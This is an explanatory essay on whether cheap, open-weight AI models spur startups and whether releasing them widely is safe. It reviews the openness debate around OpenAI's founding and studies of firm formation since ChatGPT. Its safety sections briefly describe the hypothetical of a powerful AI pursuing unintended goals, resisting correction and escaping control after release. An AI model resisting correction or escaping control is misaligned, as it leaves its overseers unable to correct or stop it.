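# Would cheap, open AI models produce a wave of startups, and is it safe to release them widely?

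## What is the "Cambrian explosion" argument, and what is set against it?

The "Cambrian explosion" argument is the claim that cheap, widely available artificial intelligence (AI) models would set off a burst of new companies and products. Its supporters usually warn that a few dominant firms could prevent this by deciding who may use the models and on what terms. Opponents expect the first very powerful AI systems to be dangerous, and would rather have a few careful actors control them than make them available to everyone. The economic argument grew out of writing about internet startups in the 2000s. A well-known early statement of the safety argument appeared in December 2015, within a week of the launch of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT.

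### The metaphor and its use for startups

The Cambrian explosion is the geologically rapid appearance of many animal forms about 540 million years ago. Scientists once thought large, complex life began then. But the geologist Reg Sprigg found fossils about 550 million years old, which predate the explosion by at least 10 million years, according to National Geographic. Business writers borrowed the phrase to suggest sudden variety, but the slower development that came before the explosion fits their story too.

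In January 2014 *The Economist* published a 14-page special report on technology startups by Ludwig Siegele, its online business and finance editor. The magazine likened the boom to a "Cambrian moment" (Marmer and Richards, 2015, *The Startup Revolution Series*). Siegele's explanation was that the ingredients of a new company had become cheap and easy to combine. *App-scale science* (Charles Day, Physics Today, 2014) gives the main example. Launching Google had taken a large investment in people and infrastructure, whereas the founders of Uber, which started in San Francisco in 2010, built a new service from existing cars, smartphones and Google's online maps. *Startup Culture And Platforms For The Academy* (Boettiger, 2014) adds open-source software, rented computing and social media to the list of ingredients. It also notes the report's contrast with the dotcom bubble of the 1990s, when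 investors put large sums into single ideas, while the newer founders tinkered and ran quick experiments.

Day also doubted that a company that only lightly combines existing parts would overturn a whole sector, as Amazon did with bookselling. Day's own latest purchase, an app that records both sides of a phone call, was "convenient, but not transformative". The number of new companies is therefore a poor measure of how much they matter.

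Paul Graham had made a similar forecast seven years earlier, without the Cambrian comparison. Graham co-founded Y Combinator, a firm that invests small sums in very young startups, and the essay Graham (2007) began as a conference talk that October. It compares startups with steel in the 1850s and computers in Graham's own lifetime. In each case, someone learns to make an expensive thing cheaply, people make many more of it, and they put it to new uses. Web startups had become so cheap that Graham expected "orders of magnitudes more" of them. Founders would no longer need an investor's permission to begin, because they could build a working product for a few tens of thousands of dollars and then show it to investors. They could also take bigger risks, much as an investor with many holdings can, because they could start several companies in a career.

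Graham thought large companies were a poor place for new ideas, and cited a founder who counted lines of code before and after selling a startup to a big firm. By that measure, the same programmers were one thirteenth as productive afterwards. This is one anecdote, Graham admitted that the measure can be dubious, and Graham's business depended on having many startups to fund. The essay is still useful for showing that investors were the obstacle in 2007. In the AI version of the argument, the obstacle is the firm that runs the model. The newsletter A Letter a Day, for instance, carries a forecast of a "Cambrian explosion" of small, specialised AI apps, whose makers may be unable to pay the leading laboratories' prices but could afford models that anyone can download.

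### How the dispute reached AI

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, as co-chairs. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. It wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and widely distributed, but the wording of the second point differs between copies. The page on OpenAI's site today has "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The text that Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the announcement ends with "as is possible safely", as does the quotation a day later in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). It is unclear when or why "safely" was removed.

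The founders' case was more about safety than startups. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Altman said the worst outcome would be one AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it. Levy asked whether open AI would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs together would restrain the occasional bad actor.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered six days after the launch with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex post that opens with a parable. A group of idealists in the 1920s worries that one nation might monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent one that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but a small mistake in assembly destroys the hemisphere, and everyone is dead within a week.

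The argument behind the parable is that open publication lets the most careless person in the world decide when an AI is switched on. "Dr. Good" will test an AI for as long as safety requires, while "Dr. Amoral" wants only to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope is that the best researchers all join Dr. Good and get far ahead. But if Dr. Good publishes the designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on before the tests are complete.

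Alexander's conclusion depends on two conditions. One is a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to superhuman ability too quick for anyone to respond. The other is a hard "control problem", meaning that a powerful AI may pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist correction. Alexander granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, many people will have roughly equal AIs and OpenAI's plan makes the most sense. He argued for a hard takeoff mostly by analogy with evolution, which took millions of years to reach early humans and only tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons. The essay is therefore more useful for identifying what the choice depends on than for proving that AI would develop that way.

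Bill Hibbard, a longtime writer on AI ethics, replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in support of a petition's aim, which was to turn public opinion firmly in favour of open AI and against large secret projects. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the researcher Viktoriya Krakovna asked which parts of the work should be open and which closed. She observed that people who worried about AI safety disagreed among themselves, and that many of them had good reason to fear putting so much power in few hands. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the same trade-off at length in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

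Alexander's essay prompted a discussion of openness inside OpenAI. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, who did not dispute Alexander's logic. Sutskever wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that the science could stay private. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The exchange is among the court records in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), and OpenAI (2024) published it in its defence after Musk sued.

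By June 2016 OpenAI's stated mission had shifted in the same direction, from spreading AI, as its launch text put it, to spreading "AI's benefits" (OpenAI, 2016). In March 2023 the company withheld the size, design and training data of its model GPT-4, citing safety and competition. In *The Openness of AI*, Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues (2023) quote Sutskever on the earlier policy: "Flat out, we were wrong." They also suspect that firms often cite safety when they want to protect a commercial lead. This is hard to check from outside, since a company with either motive would act the same way.

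### Models, weights and gatekeepers

In 2015 the debate was about publishing research and code. Today it is mostly about finished models. Suppose two founders sell plumbers an app that turns a few words dictated after a job into an invoice. Instead of building their own AI to understand the dictation, they use a *foundation model*, a large AI model that its developer trained for general use and that others build applications on. Writing invoices probably does not require a *frontier model*, which is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time.

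The founders can get their model in two ways. The developer of a *closed model* keeps its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its answers. The app sends each plumber's words to the developer's computers and receives the reply through a paid online connection called an *API* (application programming interface). If a model has *open weights*, anyone can download them, run the model on their own or rented machines, and modify it.

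Open weights alone do not make a model *open-source AI*. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released *The Open Source AI Definition* in 2024 after two years of work. InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024) explains that people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The definition also requires the developer to supply the code and information about the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release the training data itself, because the Open Source Initiative feared that a stricter rule would leave only a tiny niche of qualifying systems. Meta's Llama models, which many people call open source, do not meet the definition, as The Decoder reported. The difference hardly matters to the founders of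 the invoice app, who can run and adapt a downloaded model without knowing how to recreate it, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to find out why the model behaves as it does.

A *gatekeeper* is a firm that controls something startups cannot do without, such as a model, computing power or a route to customers. A startup might worry about a gatekeeper that is also a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers of closed models, both sell coding tools that compete with those of the code-writing company Cursor. If Cursor had built a product on either rival's API, it would have depended on a competitor for the underlying model. When Cursor launched its own model in March 2026, a developer noticed within a day that it was a version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open* describes how Cursor had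 trained Kimi K2.5 further for programming.

### The two arguments as premises

The economic case runs as follows.

1. Cheap tools lower the cost of trying out a business idea, so more people start companies.
2. More companies means more variety, and some of what they try turns out to be very valuable, in ways that nobody could have picked in advance.
3. A gatekeeper would have both the power and the motive to suppress much of that variety.

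Its supporters conclude that access to AI models should be wide, and out of any single firm's control.

The safety case also has three premises.

1. The first very powerful AI systems can do great harm, either because someone misuses them or because nobody can control them.
2. Wide release multiplies the number of people able to cause that harm.
3. A developer cannot undo a release once others hold copies.

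Its supporters conclude that such systems should start out in few hands.

All six premises can be true at once, and the second premise of each argument uses the same arithmetic. Suppose that each person with a given tool has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing something extraordinary with it, independently of the rest. Among five people, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.5 percent. Among a thousand, it is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent. This is an excellent reason to hand out the tool if the extraordinary thing is the next Google, and an excellent reason not to if it is a catastrophe. The cases differ in who is harmed by a bad result. When a startup fails, its founders and backers lose time and money, whereas the disasters Alexander had in mind would harm everyone.

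Some of the premises are more open to dispute than others. In his reply about Dr. Evil, Altman in effect denies that the thousand holders are independent, since he expects the well-meaning ones to use their AIs to stop the rest. That is more plausible for misuse, where defenders can watch for an attack, than for a system that escapes control soon after someone switches it on. Sutskever's email narrows the second safety premise to someone unscrupulous with "overwhelming" amounts of hardware, which few people have. On the economic side, Alexander rejected the third premise. He argued that Microsoft had once seemed certain to dominate computing through Windows, but Apple and Google outcompeted it, and that governments could also break up a firm that grew too strong. The irreversibility of release is the least contested point. Even the 270 or so organisations behind a July 2026 open letter in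 favour of open weights, set out in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released.

The two conclusions conflict only over models that startups need and that are also powerful enough to be dangerous. Someone could consistently want open weights for the model behind an invoice app and strict limits on frontier models. Where the conclusions do conflict, the choice is hard, because restricting a model to a few organizations creates the gatekeepers that the economic case warns about.

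### Cheap, open, and not controlled by one firm

A model can be cheap, open, or free of any single firm's control without being all three, but people on both sides often speak of "access" as one thing.

A model can be cheap without being open. According to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, in early 2026 Alibaba charged $0.10 per million input tokens (the word fragments used to measure text) for the Flash version of its Qwen 3.5 model, while Anthropic charged $3.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A startup that chooses Alibaba's service saves about 97 percent on input, but Alibaba still runs the computers and can change the terms. A related Qwen model has open weights and runs on a single graphics card that costs about $2,000 secondhand, and a startup that downloads it keeps its copy whatever Alibaba does next. The largest open models can still be expensive to use because they need far more hardware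 than one card.

Freedom from a single controller depends on how many usable suppliers there are, so several rival firms selling closed models can provide it without anyone releasing weights. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models, offers some evidence of such a spread. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that usage there was divided among Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and many smaller suppliers, with open-weight models handling 69.1 percent of the traffic in one week. The wider market may be more concentrated, because customers who choose such a marketplace presumably like to switch. If only one company released strong open weights, startups could keep using the copies they had, but they would still depend on that company for anything better.

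The safety objection is stronger against some of the three than others. Adding more suppliers of closed models puts more developers in the race that worried Alexander. A very cheap API gives many more people access to a model, some of them malicious. The developer can still cut off a customer or shut the service down, but it can't cut off access to open weights once they are released.

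## Why would cheaper tools lead to more startups?

Nobody can tell in advance which new companies will succeed. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, by the economists Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, describes investment in startups as a series of experiments, in which most ventures fail completely and a few become extremely successful. An experiment might be building a prototype or selling to a first group of customers. The *cost of experimentation* is the cost of finding out whether a business idea works. When it falls, people can afford to test ideas they would previously have left alone.

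### A worked example

Suppose that testing an idea costs *c*, that the idea succeeds with probability *p*, and that success is worth *V*. On average the test is worth making when

*pV* > *c*.

An idea with a 2 percent chance of becoming a $10 million business is worth $200,000 on average. If testing it costs $500,000, the expected result is a loss of $300,000. If testing it costs $50,000, the expected result is a gain of $150,000, even though the idea still has a 98 percent chance of failing.

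At least one expense, AI services, has fallen tenfold for some startups. Maruthavanan (2025), in *The AI cost collapse is changing what's possible for startups*, reported that some had spent their first $500,000 on OpenAI's services alone, and a year later were getting better results for $50,000. Maruthavanan runs a fund that invests in AI startups and therefore has a reason to be enthusiastic.

By the same inequality, an idea is worth testing only if its chance of success *p* is at least *c*/*V*. That minimum is 5 percent at the higher cost and 0.5 percent at the lower cost. The lower cost therefore makes it worthwhile to test stranger ideas, as well as more of them. Each of the added ideas has a chance of success between 0.5 and 5 percent, so at least 95 percent of them should fail. We can't calculate from the formula how many ideas people have in that range.

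Strange ideas are also easy to misjudge. The investor Fred Wilson turned down Airbnb in 2009 because his firm could not picture "air mattresses on the living room floors as the next hotel room". Such mistakes matter less when ideas are cheap to test, because a founder needs to persuade fewer people and an investor with $500,000 can try ten ideas instead of one. If each idea has an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 2 percent to about 18 percent.

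Investors usually fund startups in stages, which makes a cheap first test even more valuable. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) gives the example of a startup that needs $4 million to reach a first milestone and another $10 million to reach a sale at $100 million. It has a 20 percent chance of passing the first stage and then a 40 percent chance of passing the second, so its chance of passing both is 8 percent. An investor who had to commit all $14 million at the start would get back $8 million on average, a loss of $6 million. But an investor who can walk away after a bad first stage pays the $10 million only one time in five. That lowers expected spending to $6 million, and the investment makes $2 million on average.

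After a successful first stage, the startup in this example has a 40 percent chance of $100 million and still needs $10 million, so it is worth $30 million. If the first stage costs $4 million, an investor should fund any startup with at least a 4/30, or 13.3 percent, chance of succeeding at that stage. Halving that cost lowers the minimum to 6.7 percent.

This model also suggests how to tell whether investors are backing long shots or worse companies. When a long shot passes its first test, its price should jump because investors didn't expect it to pass. In the example, a startup with a 20 percent chance of passing becomes five times as valuable when it does, and one with a 10 percent chance becomes ten times as valuable. The price of a company that was likely to pass, but has less to offer if it does, would not jump like this.

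### What happened when startups could rent computing

The closest thing to an experiment on this question began in 2006, when Amazon opened its cloud computing services to outside developers. Before it had any customers, an internet company in the 1990s had to buy enough servers, databases and networking equipment to cope if it became popular. With the cloud, it could rent a little and add more as demand grew. Renting costs more per unit than owning, and Dropbox, a file-storage company that started on Amazon's machines in 2007, eventually moved to its own. The cloud therefore mainly lowered the cost of finding out whether a product would work.

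Ewens and colleagues examined the first early-stage investments in 8,961 American startups between 2002 and 2010. They counted eight industry segments as affected by the cloud, including software, retail, media, travel and online consumer services. Their comparison group included drugs, medical devices, semiconductors and energy, where rented servers made little difference to the cost of a first trial. They compared how much each group changed after 2005. A general boom or recession should affect both groups, so a change in the first group alone is more likely to come from the cloud.

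First investments in the affected industries fell by 15 to 27 percent relative to those in other industries, or by $670,000 to $1.3 million. By the third year, surviving companies in the two groups had raised similar amounts in total, as one would expect if only the early experiments had become cheaper. The number of startups that received a first investment each year rose from about 375 to more than 700 in the affected industries, and from 350 to about 450 in the others. If the affected industries had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have reached about 480, so the cloud may account for about 220 additional startups a year.

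Investors also began to make many small investments in these companies, give each one less attention, and drop most of them after the first round, an approach that people in the business call "spray and pray". Among investors already active before 2006, the probability of taking a board seat at the first investment fell by about 21 percent. The founders were younger and less likely to have started a company before, so the people who probably most needed guidance got less of it. Ewens and colleagues connect this with the spread of accelerators, programmes that give groups of new founders a short course of mentoring and a little money. The first, Y Combinator, began in 2005, and by 2018 estimates of their number ranged from 300 to more than 2,000.

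The evidence that these companies were long shots is good but not overwhelming. Startups in the affected industries that raised a second round had gained 15 to 20 percent more in value since the first than comparable startups in other industries. The gain was larger where none of the founders had run a company before, which fits the long-shot explanation. But the researchers had both valuations for only 1,066 startups, about one in eight. Failures rose by about 5 percentage points among startups backed by the established investors, but the increase across all investors was too small to distinguish from zero. In the whole sample, 51 percent of startups had gone out of business by the end of 2015.

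Other things changed in those years too, and Ewens and colleagues tried to rule them out. Their results held when they left out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for startup investment, and when they removed companies connected with smartphone apps. When they assumed that the cloud had arrived a year earlier or later, the main effects disappeared. They allow that free programming tools may have contributed, which would also have worked by making startups cheaper to start. A bigger limitation is that the data cover only startups that raised venture capital, so they leave out the founders Graham expected to begin without investors, unless those founders raised it later.

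The study also found a limit to the variety of startups that cheaper tools encourage. Investment in the comparison industries did not fall, but their share did, because the new money went to businesses that could learn a lot from a small early test. A web service can find out in weeks whether anyone wants it, while a cancer drug or a new energy technology takes years and a lot of money. Cheap AI may favor the same kinds of businesses, since a language model can help write an app in an afternoon but cannot shorten the years a trial must follow its patients. The studies of startups founded since ChatGPT address whether AI has so far had an effect as large as the cloud's.

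### New combinations

People try more of the ideas they already have when testing is cheaper, and the theory of recombination gives a reason to expect more new ideas as well. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models invention as combining existing ideas, much as a plant breeder crosses varieties. In Weitzman's example, Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials as the filament of a light bulb before one worked with the rest of the apparatus. Others could then combine the bulb with something else to make a desk lamp or a headlight.

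The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of building blocks. With *n* blocks there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 blocks give 45 pairs and 20 give 190. A new block can be paired with every old one, so measuring a widely useful tool by its sales understates its importance. For the founders of the plumbers' invoice app, a model that processes speech is a new block, and the smartphone and the standard invoice are old ones.

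Most combinations, however, are useless, and finding the useful ones requires testing. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on Weitzman's theory, works through a case in which 1 percent of pairs are useful. A stock of 100 ideas gives 4,950 pairs and 49 new ideas, which then join the stock. Growth is slow at first, but six rounds later there are 153 million untested pairs. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US output of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for only 21 million tests. From then on, the supply of ideas hardly matters, and progress depends on the capacity to test them.

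Cheaper tools relax that limit but don't remove it. If a test cost $100,000, the same economy could afford 210 million tests, enough for all the pairs in that round. But the good pairs would then bring the next round's total to more than a trillion. Weitzman's theory therefore gives a strong reason to want cheap experiments, but little reason to think that having more possible products would by itself make anyone richer.

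The quality of the new combinations also matters. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) treats each combination as a random draw of a certain quality, so progress means beating the best one so far. If quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, one draw in two beats a quality of 0 and about one in six beats a quality of 1, but beating a quality of 5 takes more than three million draws on average. Explosive growth in the number of combinations can then be just enough to keep progress steady. All this is theory, and Teng, in a more recent economics paper, calls the empirical evidence thin. These theories are best for identifying possible bottlenecks and much less reliable for forecasting how many companies a cheap AI model will lead to.

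### Inventions by users

Economists call technologies that are useful almost everywhere *general-purpose technologies*. The standard account is a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who had in mind the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Such a technology has many uses, keeps improving, and makes it worthwhile for its users to invent things of their own. The last property matters most for startups. An electric motor doesn't help a factory until someone redesigns the machines around it, and the motor's maker can't do that for every trade.

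Better chips make it worthwhile to design new devices, and more devices increase the demand for better chips. But chipmakers and device makers each receive only part of the benefit they create, so both tend to invest too little. A chipmaker that charges a high price discourages new devices by taking some of the reward for inventing them, but one that earns very little has less reason to improve its chips. The theory thus supports wide access to AI models, but it does not imply that the best price is zero.

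Stout and Fruits of the International Center for Law & Economics, a policy institute, apply this theory to AI in *AI, Entrepreneurialism, and the Next Technological Ecosystem* (2025). They point to the American telephone network, where until 1968 customers could attach only equipment that AT&T supplied. Anyone who wanted to sell an answering machine or an early modem had no legal way to connect it. The opposite case is the IBM personal computer, whose published specifications let thousands of companies make compatible hardware and software.

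These examples make it plausible that permission matters, but they don't show how much. Stout and Fruits themselves mention that Apple's tightly controlled computers also attracted many software companies, partly because developers could rely on the computers to stay the same. The early semiconductor firms had access to AT&T's patents, but they also had the American military as a customer.

### What stays scarce

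In the worked example, *c* fell and *V* stayed at $10 million. That is reasonable if only one founder gets a cheap tool, but a cheap AI model is available to every competitor. If ten similar companies appear and competition reduces the prize to $1 million, the minimum probability worth funding returns to 5 percent, where it was before the tools became cheap. The idea with a 2 percent chance is not worth a $50,000 test if the prize falls below $2.5 million.

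Graham predicted in 2007 that founders would no longer be able to wait to act on a good idea, but was not worried about the competition. The number of startups that can succeed isn't fixed, Graham wrote, because people's desires are practically unlimited. That is a fair answer for the economy as a whole, but it is less comforting to a particular founder, since competition may pass most of the gains to customers as lower prices. A wave of new companies could therefore do a lot of good while making poor returns for the people who start and fund them.

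Companies that share tools can still differ in other ways. Impink (2022), in *Outsourcing IT and Technological Differentiation*, followed about 3,400 startups that made apps, some of which moved to a cloud platform. After moving, startups used programming tools more like those of potential rivals, but their tools for collecting and analysing data became more distinctive. Their product descriptions also diverged, and investors rewarded the combination of standard programming tools and unusual data tools. Impink matched the startups by age, size, region and industry, but they chose whether to move, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. Maruthavanan saw a similar pattern among AI startups, where "having AI isn't special anymore" and the advantage lies in data, knowledge of a trade, and access to customers.

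Access to customers may be the largest of these, because finding customers is part of the cost of a test. Suppose the $500,000 test consists of $100,000 for AI and $400,000 for salaries and finding customers. A tenfold fall in the price of AI then saves $90,000, and the minimum probability of success drops only from 5 to 4.1 percent. The effect is greater if AI also does work that the founders would have paid people to do. Stout and Fruits write that a small team can now build in a weekend a prototype that once cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, though they give no data for this. Somebody still has to get plumbers to try the invoice app. One founder told Maruthavanan that production costs were crashing "while distribution stays just as hard to crack". A large company that already sells software to plumbers has distribution and other complementary assets, which are what a firm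 needs besides the technology itself to profit from it.

Investors and customers also have limited attention. Y Combinator received about 1,000 applications a year when Graham wrote, and he found the thought of 10,000 "alarming". Customers have less time than investors to compare companies. If a hundred companies promise an app that turns dictation into invoices, a plumber can't test them all, and an app that sometimes gets the total wrong may cost more than it saves. Maruthavanan has seen companies lose more from a cheap model's errors than they saved on computing. A new company without a reputation has to convince customers that its product won't lose them money this way, and a cheaper model doesn't make that easier.

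## Has cheap AI produced more startups so far?

Since late 2022, new firms have appeared faster in the American industries best able to use *generative AI*, which produces text, images and code. Estimates of the difference range from about 4 to 20 percent, depending partly on which firms the researchers count. There is much less evidence on whether the new firms last or offer anything new.

Most of the studies use the same design as the cloud study, but they sort industries, places or companies by how much AI could help them, and compare the periods before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They measure the change in one group relative to another, so a finding of "20 percent more startups" doesn't mean that the country has 20 percent more startups. Suppose two groups of industries each had 100 new firms a year before the release, and afterwards the group AI could help more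 has 115 and the other has 95. Entry has risen 21 percent in the first group relative to the second, but the total has risen only 5 percent, from 200 to 210. Some founders may simply have switched industries.

### New firms in the United States

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, measured each industry's exposure to AI by how much it relies on occupations that involve the work tasks people bring to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic publishes an index of these tasks. Software scores high, car making and health care are in the middle, and mining and delivery score low. The researchers then counted the firms founded each year from 2020 to 2024 in a commercial database of American businesses. After 2022, the number of new firms rose over 20 percent more in industries with above-median exposure than in the others.

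They got a smaller estimate from monthly Census Bureau data on applications for the tax number that every American employer needs. Up to April 2025, applications rose 3.8 percent more in the exposed sectors, and applications from corporations rose 5.5 percent more. Not every application leads to a firm, and the data cover only about 20 broad sectors, which combine exposed industries with unexposed ones. Combining them would shrink any measured effect, but a fivefold gap is still a good reason not to rely on the 20 percent figure alone.

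The index of exposure has weaknesses too. More than half of the industries have no measurable exposure, so the comparison is largely between industries that use AI at least a little and industries that don't. The conversations date from December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, so an industry could score high partly because many AI startups had already entered it. The ranking of industries agrees fairly well with two widely used measures that do not rely on Claude, which eases this concern. An index from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot also gave similar results.

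*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, measures how much AI could help with the tasks of starting a business in a given industry. Language models produced the scores from entrepreneurship handbooks, business guides and case studies, and the scores were checked against a survey of 582 new American entrepreneurs. Firm formation rose by over 10 percent in industries where AI could help more. The increase came where AI is useful and experimentation is critical, as expected if AI makes experiments cheaper. The dissertation found no evidence that the increase came from capital moving between industries or from AI filling gaps in founders' skills. *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, by Marchesi and Tang, appears to be an earlier stage of the project. It had already found a significant increase in firm formation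 using data that end in the third quarter of 2023, so if AI was the cause, it had an effect within a year.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, counted only companies listed in Crunchbase and PitchBook, which cover the kind of startup likely to seek venture capital. They divided the country into 8,665 combinations of industry and state. In those more exposed to AI, the number of startups founded each quarter rose by about 6 percent, and the number of active startups by about 1 percent. This count is probably the closest to what people usually mean by startups, since a new firm in a general business database may be a shop or a one-person consultancy.

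The new firms are also more spread out. Bena and colleagues found that entry in exposed industries grew more in counties where few people already worked in the industry, and more outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states with the most venture capital. This fits Graham's expectation that founders would depend less on investors.

### New firms in China

*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used far more data. It mapped 12.8 million firms that registered in China between 2021 and 2024 onto 166,156 hexagonal cells, each about 5 square kilometres. It used AI patents filed between 2010 and 2019 as a sign of local AI skills, and only 6 percent of the cells had any. It then compared cells with and without AI patents in the same city and quarter, so a boom or a new policy that affected a whole city equally would not produce a difference.

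After ChatGPT's release, cells with AI patents each gained about five more new firms a quarter than cells without them. They gained nearly eight more small firms but about three fewer large ones. Small firms are those with registered capital (the sum that the owners pledge to the company) below 1 million yuan, or roughly $140,000. Across 10,183 cells and eight quarters, the five extra firms a quarter add up to about 410,000, or 6.0 percent of all firms registered in China in that time. The largest increases were in retail and business services, while the number of new firms changed little or fell in construction and manufacturing.

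The 6.0 percent figure is sensitive to extreme values. When the researchers limited the influence of those values, the estimate of five extra firms fell to 3.7 by one method and 2.5 by another. The same multiplication would then give a share of 4.4 or 3.0 percent.

A more serious problem is that the study compares changes in the number of new firms instead of growth rates. The cells with AI patents are mostly in big cities and tend to be more developed. If a busy district goes from 50 new small firms a quarter to 80, and a quiet one goes from 5 to 8, both have grown by 60 percent, but the method counts 27 extra firms in the busy district. In these years, small-firm entry nearly doubled across China and large-firm entry roughly halved. Busy districts would therefore show a larger rise in new small firms and a larger fall in new large ones even if AI skills made no difference.

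Cai and colleagues ran a related test on cells where more firms had started before 2019 than the number of AI patents would predict. The effect on small firms was about 85 percent smaller in those cells. But they make up about half of all cells, so a typical one probably has much less startup activity than a cell with AI patents. The test makes a purely mechanical explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

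Chen (2026), a finance economist at MIT, raised a different objection in a discussion that shares the paper's title: the total capital pledged to new firms may have fallen. Assuming small firms average 0.5 million yuan of registered capital and large ones 2 million, Chen estimated that the total fell from about 6.25 million to 4.4 million yuan per cell each quarter, or by some 1.2 trillion yuan a year nationally. Chen called this estimate very rough, and registered capital is a promise to pay over several years, not money spent. It is still unclear whether many marginal companies have replaced a smaller number of ambitious ones. Chen also asked why local AI expertise should matter so much if AI is supposed to help people who lack expertise.

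### Smaller teams and fewer junior jobs

Cheap AI seems to have reduced staffing at startups that already existed. Gupta and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to track the staff of 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. For each company, they estimated the share of its tasks just before ChatGPT came out that AI could do. They estimate that a startup would have cut its staff by about 7.5 percent if AI could do all of its tasks, and that a typical startup, where AI could do 30 to 40 percent of them, cut its staff by 2 to 3 percent.

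Hiring hardly changed, but more people left, most of them junior employees or people who did the work rather than managed it. Those who left exposed startups were more likely to be out of work for six months and to take a lower-paid job afterwards. The cuts were much deeper where a founder could program. At full exposure, the estimated cut is about 19 percent where founders have a computer science degree, compared with 3 to 5 percent where they have no technical background. This is some evidence that the companies were actually using AI, because technical founders were best placed to adopt it early.

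The remaining staff produced more code. Among the one-fifth of startups whose public programming work the researchers could trace, full exposure was associated with a 64 percent rise in code contributions. More code doesn't necessarily mean more business, but exposed startups also became more likely to rank in the top fifth by sales. At full exposure, their chance of raising venture capital in a given period rose by 21 percent, which implies a rise of about 6 to 8 percent for a typical company.

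New firms were also smaller. Bena and colleagues estimate that startups in exposed fields had about 25 percent fewer employees at the end of their first year (the average startup in their data had 4.6). Because there were more of these firms, total employment in firms less than two years old still rose by 7.4 percent in exposed industries relative to others, while employment in older firms did not change significantly. Gupta and colleagues found that jobs at new startups roughly offset the losses at existing ones, leaving a statistically insignificant net fall of 0.5 percent. The share of managers rose, so the new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who had lost theirs.

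### Who gets the money?

GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, came out before ChatGPT, so its release is a partly separate test. *Generative AI and Firm-level Productivity* (2024) compares software startups with similar companies that had less use for Copilot, and finds that the time to a first round of funding fell by about 20 percent. The effect was strongest for founders with technical or managerial experience, which fits the results on technical founders better than it fits the idea that AI lets anyone start a company. Cai and colleagues did find more first-time founders in China, but the change was small. The share of founders who had recently started another firm fell by 0.4 percentage points, from 27.5 percent.

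Impink and Wright (2025), in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, found a less favourable result. They matched software startups that used generative AI while developing their products in the open with similar ones that did not, and the AI users raised about 15 percent less funding. The gap was larger in markets with many similar adopters, as one would expect when competitors all have the same tool. Startups aiming at broad markets raised about 30 percent more if they adopted AI within six months of its release, but this advantage apparently lasted only until more competitors caught up.

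A company with lower costs may need to raise less money. Investors seem to have reacted much as they did to the cloud. Gupta and colleagues found that venture capital firms with more exposed portfolios made about 7 percent more first investments, but these were 12 percent smaller. The total they invested did not change significantly. The 15 percent shortfall could therefore reflect weaker companies, lower costs, or both.

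The largest sums have gone to the companies that make the models. Venture investors put $412.7 billion into American companies in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and 86 percent of it went to AI, according to the *Venture Monitor* (2026), a joint report by the data company PitchBook and the investors' trade association NVCA. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* reports, citing PitchBook, that OpenAI and Anthropic took over 60 percent of the money. The reported rounds add up to somewhat less. OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $30 billion in the first quarter, according to GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*, and Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second. That makes $217 billion, or 53 percent of the total.

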